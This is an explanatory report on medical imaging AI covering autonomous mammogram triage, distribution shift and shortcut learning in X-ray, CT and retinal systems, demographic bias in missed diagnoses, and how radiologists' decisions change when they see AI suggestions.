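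A retrospective Norwegian study of another AI system covered 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a picture in thin layers. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that using AI to select scans for human reading could cut radiologists' reading volume by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

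The rest of the case comes from the company. In its press release, Vara (2026) credits the certificate to seven years of monitoring its AI in use and to a safety system that returns a site to full human reading if performance shifts. Neither the release nor the chief executive's post gives the share of mammograms the certified system clears or the number of cancers it misses. A notified body, an organisation that assesses products for European certification, reviewed the evidence, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the body. Regulators may well have seen convincing data, but screening programmes and independent researchers can't check it.

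No screening programme is known to have adopted autonomous triage as of early December 2026. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes would not do so "tomorrow", and national guidelines would have to allow it first. If German guidelines allowed it, autonomous triage could spread quickly in Germany, where Vara says more than half of the screening programme already uses its software in other modes.

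Vara had a precedent in chest imaging. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European clearance for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist (The Verge, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). Radiologists had resisted full automation of their work for several years. ChestLink showed that AI could be certified in Europe to report images no radiologist reads, but it is weak evidence about mammograms. Chest X-rays can show many diseases, usually in people who are already unwell, whereas screening mammograms are used to look for one disease in women without symptoms.

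### Radiologists' time against missed cancers and trust

The main argument for leaving mammograms unread by radiologists is that radiologists are in short supply, and demand for them is growing. Germany will extend insurance cover for screening to women from age 45, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Mammografie-Screening künftig ab 45 Jahren Kassenleistung* (2026). DocCheck reports that German guidelines already accept that AI could take over part of double reading with results at least as good.

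But a programme can save much of this work while a radiologist still reads every mammogram. The figures below use the proportions from MASAI and PRAIM and leave out consensus meetings.

| Reading rule | Readings per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists for every mammogram, with or without warnings | 2,000 |
| MASAI: one radiologist for most, two for high-risk | about 1,080 |
| None for clearly normal, two for the rest | about 870 |
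| None for clearly normal, one for the rest | about 430 |

MASAI's rule requires about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women than double reading. Leaving mammograms tagged normal unread and keeping two readers for the others saves only about 210 more. This saves proportionally less time, because mammograms tagged normal are quicker to read. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on them and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, the 57% of readings that the PRAIM simulation removed would have taken only about 43% of the reading time.

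If radiologists don't read the scans that software tags as normal, they will miss a small number of cancers they would otherwise have found. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged normal, or about one in 4,300. With two readings each, that is about 8,600 readings, or 93 hours of work, for each cancer. A programme short of staff could argue that radiologists would find more cancers by spending those hours on suspicious cases. This may be right, but only if the programme does use the time that way. Even then, the women whose cancers were missed would not benefit.

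In the AI group, where at least one reader used the AI viewer, radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or one in 7,700. Chance could explain the lower rate, but radiologists may also look less carefully at scans tagged normal. If so, having a human read these scans is less useful than it seems, which slightly weakens the case for continuing to do it.

A radiologist also uses information that is not in the image. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms the woman had reported. A programme in which no radiologist reads some mammograms would need another way to make sure someone acts on a lump mentioned to the radiographer.

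There is little evidence on whether women would trust the arrangement. Only 0.2% declined to join MASAI, which suggests that few Swedish women object to AI in screening, but women had to opt out in person and knew a radiologist would still read their mammogram. In a policy brief on German mammography screening, Global Health Hub Germany (2026) warns that complying with the EU's AI law does not by itself ensure that patients get a clear explanation when AI is involved in their care. A woman who learns only after a cancer diagnosis that no person looked at her earlier mammogram may lose trust in screening, even if two radiologists would also have missed the cancer.

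## Why accuracy falls in new hospitals, patients and machines

MASAI used one brand of mammography machine, and most retinopathy trials covered a handful of clinics. Another hospital using the same software may have different patients, scanners or diagnostic habits from those represented in the developers' data. This difference, called distribution shift, can lower accuracy even though the software has not changed, and the screen usually shows the clinician no warning.

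### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for an image and Y for its label, such as "bleed" or "no bleed". P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of image and label in a given hospital. It can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of shift according to which part of the distribution of images and labels changes. One part, P(Y | X), is the probability of a label for a given image. Another, P(X | Y), describes what images look like among patients with a given label.

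In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the Singapore Eye Research Institute developed a retinal system on photographs that experts had taken in hospitals through dilated pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it in house-to-house screening of 11,199 people across India, where field workers used a handheld camera and no dilating drops. The system correctly classified only 62.7% of the eyes with referable retinopathy and 85.7% of the gradable eyes without it. A network learns the link between image and disease only for images like those in its training data, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC can all fall when the images change, though they can also rise if the new images are easier to classify.

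In prior shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but diseased and healthy images look the same as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but predictive values change, and a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity at each hospital, specificity was similar (25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai), but the positive predictive value was 1.5% at NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai.

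In concept shift, the link between image and label changes, so the same image can have a different label in another hospital. The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH labels were stricter. This shift can change every measure of accuracy, even if the software gives the same answers.

Hospitals usually differ in more than one of these ways. Mount Sinai had both sicker patients and looser labels, and the published figures are not enough to fully separate their effects.

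### A commercial bleed detector at Emory

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, studied a bleed detector that had processed 52,719 head CTs in one year at Emory University's hospitals in Georgia. According to Willemink's *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, the same company makes this detector and the product in the Alabama triage study.

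There were too many scans to regrade by hand, so the researchers took the reference standard from the radiologists' reports. Three residents labelled 500 scans, and senior radiologists checked 100 of these. The team refined its instructions to GPT-4o, a general language model, on the other 400 reports and tested it on the 100 checked ones. GPT-4o then extracted the presence, size, age and location of any bleed from the remaining reports. The team excluded uncertain cases and bleeds after surgery, which left 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed.

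The software had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 97.4%. The figures from its FDA clearance were 93.6% and 92.3%. Sensitivity depended heavily on the type of bleed:

| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Smaller | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

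The full paper appeared in December 2025 and covered 101,944 scans from 74,142 patients at 17 hospitals. Willemink, who writes for the imaging-data company Segmed, reports that specificity was 97.6% but sensitivity among outpatients was only 72.2%. The groups with low sensitivity probably overlap, because people with a sudden, large bleed usually go to an emergency department, so outpatients are likely to have more small and old bleeds. Willemink suspects that the software's developer trained it mostly on acute emergency scans, but the developer has not published its training data.

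The overall figure conceals most of this variation. If w is the share of bleeds that were small, and every report gave a size, then:

75.2w + 95.9(1 − w) = 81.5, which gives w = 0.70

That implies roughly these counts:

| | Bleeds | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,182 | 1,641 | 541 |
| Large | 954 | 915 | 39 |
| All | 3,136 | 2,556 | 580 |

About 93% of the missed bleeds were small. The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of patients. If only 11% of the bleeds had been small, the software's detection rates for each size would have given an overall rate of 93.6%, the same as in its clearance. The clearance data may not have had that mix, but a 12-point gap is possible even if both measurements were correct.

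Failures in a rare group are even easier to overlook. Suppose 5% of a hospital's bleeds are in outpatients. Software that found 90% of the other bleeds but none of these would still have an overall sensitivity of 85.5%.

Other factors may have contributed to the gap. Specificity at Emory was five points higher than in the clearance data, as would be expected with a higher threshold. A different software version or a shift in scores could have had the same effect.

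Errors in GPT-4o's labels could also make the software look worse than it is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the language model labels all of them correctly but also reports a bleed in 10% of the other 900. A perfect detector would then flag only 100 of the 190 scans labeled as bleeds, so its sensitivity would appear to be 53%.

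Far fewer errors would have been enough at Emory. If the software's true sensitivity was 93.6%, about 420 false labels among the 3,136 would have pulled the measured figure down to 81.5%, assuming that the software rarely flagged those scans. That is less than 1% of the scans without a bleed. GPT-4o's specificity was 97% in the team's test, but 100 reports are too few to tell an error rate of 3% from one below 1%. (It cannot have been 3% across all the scans, because the measured sensitivity would then have been below 60%.)

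The overall sensitivity is therefore uncertain, but there is better evidence that the products are weaker at detecting small bleeds. The Seoul comparison, in which neuroradiologists read the scans themselves, found this weakness in all four products. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a 2026 review of AI for head injuries, also found that several systems did better on larger lesions.

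### Retinopathy software in North India and the Pilbara

Products can vary widely in performance when the camera and clinic are new to all of them. For *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to test their software around Chandigarh in North India, on photographs taken with a low-cost camera and without dilating drops. One company declined. Another, whose product had FDA approval, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The published results cover only the other three, so they probably overstate the performance of the group as a whole.

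Optometrists photographed 500 eyes of 250 people, and an ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 133 of the eyes. One AI product flagged 446 of the 500. The best-performing product had a specificity of 96.0% but a sensitivity of 68.4% (95% interval 60% to 76%).

The company behind that product spent four months adjusting it, and the researchers then tested it on 343 patients at a health centre in Punjab. The software detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 9 of 34 eyes with macular oedema. For retinopathy of any grade, the paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. These figures must be swapped, because the software flagged only 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189. The sensitivity was therefore about 65%, no better than before the adjustments.

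Accuracy does not always fall in a new population. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Drinkwater, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on 94 people in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Sixty-six were First Nations people, whom developers have rarely included in training or testing.

| System | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Specificity, First Nations | Specificity, other Australians | Images rejected (of 188) |
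|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA (Google) | 100% (91–100%) | 94.8% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 4 |
| RetCAD | 97.4% (87–99.5%) | 97.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 9 |
| SELENA+ | 91.7% (78–97%) | 80.8% | 89.6% | 66.7% | 24 |

The results are encouraging, but only 39 images showed referable disease, and many were pairs showing the left and right eyes of the same person, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. Only two of the 39 came from other Australians, too few to compare sensitivity between the groups.

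Drinkwater and colleagues suggest that ethnic bias may explain the lower specificity of SELENA+, whose developers trained it on a largely Chinese population. But in their data, 16 of the 24 false positives came from the other Australians, who made up less than a third of the participants, which complicates that explanation. Something else about those patients may have mattered, but the sample is too small to find out what.

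RetCAD's sensitivity of 97.4% in the Pilbara is also far above its 70.4% in Greifswald at the manufacturer's threshold. Part of the difference may come from the reference standard, which was an eye examination in Greifswald but a grading of the same photographs in the Pilbara. The software versions may also have differed. A hospital comparing two published sensitivities should first check that both studies defined and looked for disease in the same way.

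### Networks that recognise the hospital

A network can also do well in testing by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that help to predict a disease but are not signs of it. Training favours any cue that reduces the error, whether or not it has medical meaning. If most patients with pneumonia come from one hospital, for example, anything that identifies the hospital helps to predict pneumonia.

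Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

The AUC on the combined images can be higher than the AUC at either hospital because it is calculated from pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. When the two collections are mixed, about 73% of these pairs consist of a diseased Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient. A network that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks all of that 73% correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

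A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of the regions it relied on highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because it could also be identified from most other regions of the image.

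The researchers then tested whether a network would exploit this. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals, and also tested each network on X-rays from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
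| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored higher on internal tests when the hospital an image came from was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, but it did no better on the Indiana images. Those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain. Still, the rise in the middle column is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

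The problem remains even when a network is trained and tested within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could also use the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

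A more extreme case came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks this way, and the networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

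DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used several methods to find out what the networks relied on. Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, the image borders and arrows drawn on the X-ray. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to alter an uninfected patient's X-ray until it resembled an infected patient's. This network changed the lungs but also added or removed side markers and text.

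These methods show which features differ, but not whether changing one changes the diagnosis. The researchers therefore swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

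Concept shift alone did not explain the drop in performance. Many of the infected patients' images came from figures in scientific papers, which tend to show obvious disease, whereas the outside collection included anyone with a positive laboratory test. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks did no better.

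Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut if the same cue works there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on the tube to identify a collapsed lung may perform well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Why errors fall unequally on different groups

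Software can also be less accurate for some patients than for others within the same hospital. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the networks labelled ill patients as having no finding. In the collection from Boston, the networks made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

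The same groups generally had fewer false positives, where the network reports disease in a healthy person. This pattern looks more like a higher threshold for reporting disease in those groups, as with some of the products in the English retinopathy comparison, than a poorer ability to read their X-rays. Poorer reading should have made both kinds of error more common.

This pattern may arise because disease was far less common in patients under 20. A network that recognises a young person's chest can reduce its training error by giving it a lower disease score, but if the same threshold is used for all ages, it will then miss more of the young people who are ill.

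The labels are another possible cause. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had tested whether it worked equally well for every group. If doctors underdiagnose a group, the labels can also carry that bias into training and testing.

The pattern differed in the NIH collection, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, although the result for people over 80 is based on only 37 images.

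Contrary to what radiologists generally assumed, X-rays contain information about a patient's race, so race could influence a model's predictions. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information barely affected the networks' performance, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. No single feature explained the result, so developers have no obvious one to remove. The finding may not apply to every kind of image. In heart ultrasound,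 *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were weaker and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups.

A network that can identify a patient's race may not use it to diagnose disease. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays. They froze each disease network and trained a new final layer to predict age, sex or race from its internal features. The more accurate these predictions were, the more the rate of missed disease tended to differ between demographic groups. For age and the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82. This supports the idea that networks use demographic information as a shortcut, but a correlation cannot prove it.

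Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. One group of networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Training methods that discourage networks from using age closed the gap with little loss of AUC. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at a new one. A network from Stanford wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate there, but in Boston it wrongly cleared women about 3 percentage points more often than men.

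Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to setting a separate threshold for each group because small groups provide too few cases to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies when age, sex and race are combined, and people do not always report their race consistently. In some cases, the only way to equalise both kinds of error is to deliberately make the software worse for one group.

### Do larger and more general models avoid these failures?

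Newer systems learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a separate label for each disease. They can answer questions about many findings and, in principle, avoid some labeling errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from three countries.

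On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several findings, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for the three main ones. But the rate at which it missed disease varied much more between patient groups than the radiologists' rate did. In a Spanish collection, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and its rates for the oldest and youngest adults differed by more than 20 points for 45. Another model of the same type gave similar results.

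If the gaps arose only because some patients are harder for anyone to diagnose, the radiologists should have had gaps of a similar size. Race could also be predicted from CheXzero's internal features with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than chance at identifying it. Training the model on reports instead of labels had not removed the demographic information.

General chatbots have also done poorly on head CT, at least in their older versions. *Where Are We Now?*, published in April 2026, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, Grok-2 and ChatGPT-4o gave the right answer about a bleed 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a medical student. In another 2026 study, *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, sensitivity ranged from 88.2% for bleeds within the brain to 61.5% for subdural bleeds, a weakness that an overall average would again have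 hidden.

The three chatbots in the first study are from 2024 and several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Neither study tested whether accuracy fell from one hospital to another. The CheXzero result is more informative because it shows that a model can match specialists on average and still make more errors for some patient groups than others. Hospitals should therefore ask for a newer model's results by group and by site too, even if its average is good.

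### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Training on more varied data helps, but it can make internal tests misleading. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital. It therefore seems to have worked better at a new hospital, even though its internal AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated its accuracy there. Size alone is not enough, since women and young patients still had more missed disease when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pooled 707,626 images from three collections. Developers can weaken the shortcut by making the disease equally common at each hospital, as in the 5% / 5% experiment, but they have to know which differences to balance.

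Retraining on local images addresses the difference more directly. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained on photographs that field workers took at 20 sites in India. Its sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity was 96.0%, far better than the Singapore system's results on similar images. But the researchers tested it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same collection for testing, so they did not show that it works at a new site. In Punjab, four months of adjustments did not clearly improve detection of retinopathy of any grade.

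Local retraining also requires enough local patients to check the result. To measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 patients with the disease. At Emory, where 6.5% of scans showed a bleed, that would mean about 2,100 scans. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, it would mean about 14,000. Each subgroup needs its own 140 cases, so many hospitals could manage the overall check but not the check for outpatients or a small ethnic group. Changing only the threshold is easier, as in Greifswald, but it cannot help if the system ranks patients wrongly.

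Image standardisation is meant to reduce the differences between images from different machines before the network processes them. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* tested a bleed detector in India after training it on scans from Canada, the United States and Brazil. The researchers adjusted the range of brightness in each scan to make blood easier to distinguish, and added a component that processes the slices of a scan as a sequence. The two changes together raised average precision, a measure of how well the system ranks scans with bleeds above other scans, from 0.77 to 0.93. It is unclear how much of the gain came from standardisation.

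Cropping and cleaning images also leaves many shortcuts in place. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs, which removed most side markers and borders, but the networks still learned to recognise the source of the images. Collecting data carefully may help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. The test covered only those two cues, so the three collections could contain others. Tools such as AutoQC, described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, can help developers find suspect images before training.

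A system can also abstain, or withhold a result, when an image is unfamiliar or too poor to judge. This is the safest response if a person then examines the patient, but it depends on the system rejecting the right images. In Punjab, graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only 4 of the 50 and graded the other 46. SELENA+ had the opposite problem in the Pilbara, where ophthalmologists could grade 13 of the 24 images it rejected. Referring everyone whose image SELENA+ rejected would lower specificity from 80.8% to 74.8% and raise sensitivity by less than one percentage point.

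Letting the software abstain works best against covariate shift, when the image itself looks different. A scan with a small bleed may still look ordinary, and the software may rely on a familiar side marker in an X-ray and give a confident answer for the wrong reason. Prior and concept shift can leave every image looking normal, so a hospital can detect them only by comparing the software's results with diagnoses across many patients.

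## How clinicians' decisions change when they see the AI's answer

The main argument for assistive systems is that clinicians and software will catch each other's errors. Software that misses small bleeds could still be safe if the radiologist finds them, and software could find what a tired radiologist misses. This depends on clinicians keeping their own judgement after they see the AI's answer, and experiments show that many do not.

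### What two readers could achieve together

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 10% of cancers, their misses are independent, and the clinic recalls every woman whom either flags. A cancer then goes undetected only if both miss it, which happens for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cancers.

The radiologist can spoil this result in two ways. One is to give up a correct finding because the AI cleared the image. Call the share of such findings that the radiologist gives up f. The other is to reject a correct flag on a cancer that the radiologist had not noticed. Call the share of such flags that the radiologist rejects r. Exactly 9% of cancers are seen only by the radiologist (0.90 × 0.10), and another 9% only by the AI, so:

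Share of cancers missed = 0.01 + 0.09f + 0.09r

| What the radiologist does | f | r | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every correct finding and accepts every correct flag | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Gives up half of the findings that the AI missed | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5% |
| Gives up 30% of those findings and rejects 30% of correct flags | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.4% |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Always ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 10% |

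Automation bias makes clinicians more likely to switch from a correct reading to the AI's wrong one. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, makes them more likely to keep a wrong reading when the AI's is correct. When the rates of these two errors, each measured over the cases where it could occur, add up to 1, the clinician and AI together are no more accurate than the better of the two alone.

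Misses are not independent either, because a faint cancer is hard for every reader to see. Suppose one cancer in ten is hard to see, and each reader misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the others. Each reader still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same 3.25% of cancers, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, even if f and r are both zero.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader independently flags 10% of healthy women by mistake, the two together flag 19%, and specificity falls from 90% to 81%. In a group of 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, the second reader would find on average 0.9 more cancers and add 89 false alarms. A radiologist can avoid many of these by dismissing the AI's false flags, but will sometimes dismiss a correct one, which raises r.

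Five radiology societies note in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI catch each other's errors.

### How far readers follow a wrong suggestion

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known of these studies, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the ratings, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

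| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the middle column shows how well these radiologists would have done alone, the wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings by 75% in the inexperienced group and 45% in the very experienced group. These reductions correspond to f in the formula above. They are probably too high, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. Over weeks of work, users would also lose trust in an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases, but a session of 50 mammograms is too short to measure this.

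A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, suggests that experts can resist some of the AI's errors. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

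The study had too few readings to show that experts are immune to the AI's errors. It also tested false marks on particular vessels, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating gives the reader nothing specific to check. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

In a triage queue, the lack of a flag also suggests that a scan shows nothing urgent. In the Alabama study of bleed triage, radiologists found about the same share of bleeds with the software as without it, so there was no sign that they had become less careful. But the study was not designed to test how carefully they read unflagged scans.

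Inexperienced readers may gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 paper on air leaking into the space around the lung, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. In the paper's own results, however, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can also need help. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that junior doctors with AI still performed worse than senior doctors with AI after adjusting for the type of scan.

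### Why accurate predictions did not help on average

Studies that plant errors in the AI's answers show how bad advice can affect clinicians, but not whether real software helps overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

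The AI was CheXpert, a research system from 2019. It had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own reached an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to them, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

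Gains on some cases and losses on others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle range. They also did better on cases they would have been unsure about without the AI, and worse on cases where they would have confidently ruled the finding out.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who weighs all the evidence correctly. They worked with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

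log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds before)

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the reader's own knowledge. The radiologists' values were about 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI roughly a quarter of the ideal weight. Underweighting alone can't explain why they sometimes did worse, because a reader who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction.

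The harm came from a second error. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI, which has analysed the same shadow, gives 35%. Compared with the 15% base rate, 35% looks like evidence for the finding, and it multiplies the odds by:

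(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

With a weight of 0.26, the multiplier is 3.05^0.26 = 1.34, so the radiologist's estimate rises from 50% to 57%. But the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account, so this update counts it twice. The AI gave only 35% despite the shadow, which may well be a reason to lower the estimate. In 22.5% of the readings that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, a reader who made this error would have moved their estimate in the wrong direction.

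The finding that radiologists underweight AI is compatible with the Cologne experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong advice. Even a reader who gives a reliable adviser exactly the right weight will sometimes accept its mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that radiologists trust AI more than its usual accuracy justifies, especially since its participants had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

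Agarwal and colleagues tested an old algorithm, and their main results cover only two broad groups of findings. A more accurate AI would give middling probabilities less often, so it might do less harm. Paying radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort was not the problem.

### Who benefits from AI assistance

The effect of AI assistance also varied widely between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the effect of AI across all findings ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For the basic judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

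Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict it either. A simpler analysis seemed to show that weaker radiologists gained more, but it used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will usually do better on them the second time, with or without AI. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the link was no longer significant. Other studies that sort readers by their unaided scores may have made the same mistake.

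A hospital can't assume that giving AI only to its junior or weaker radiologists will produce the largest gain. How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may matter more than experience or skill. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

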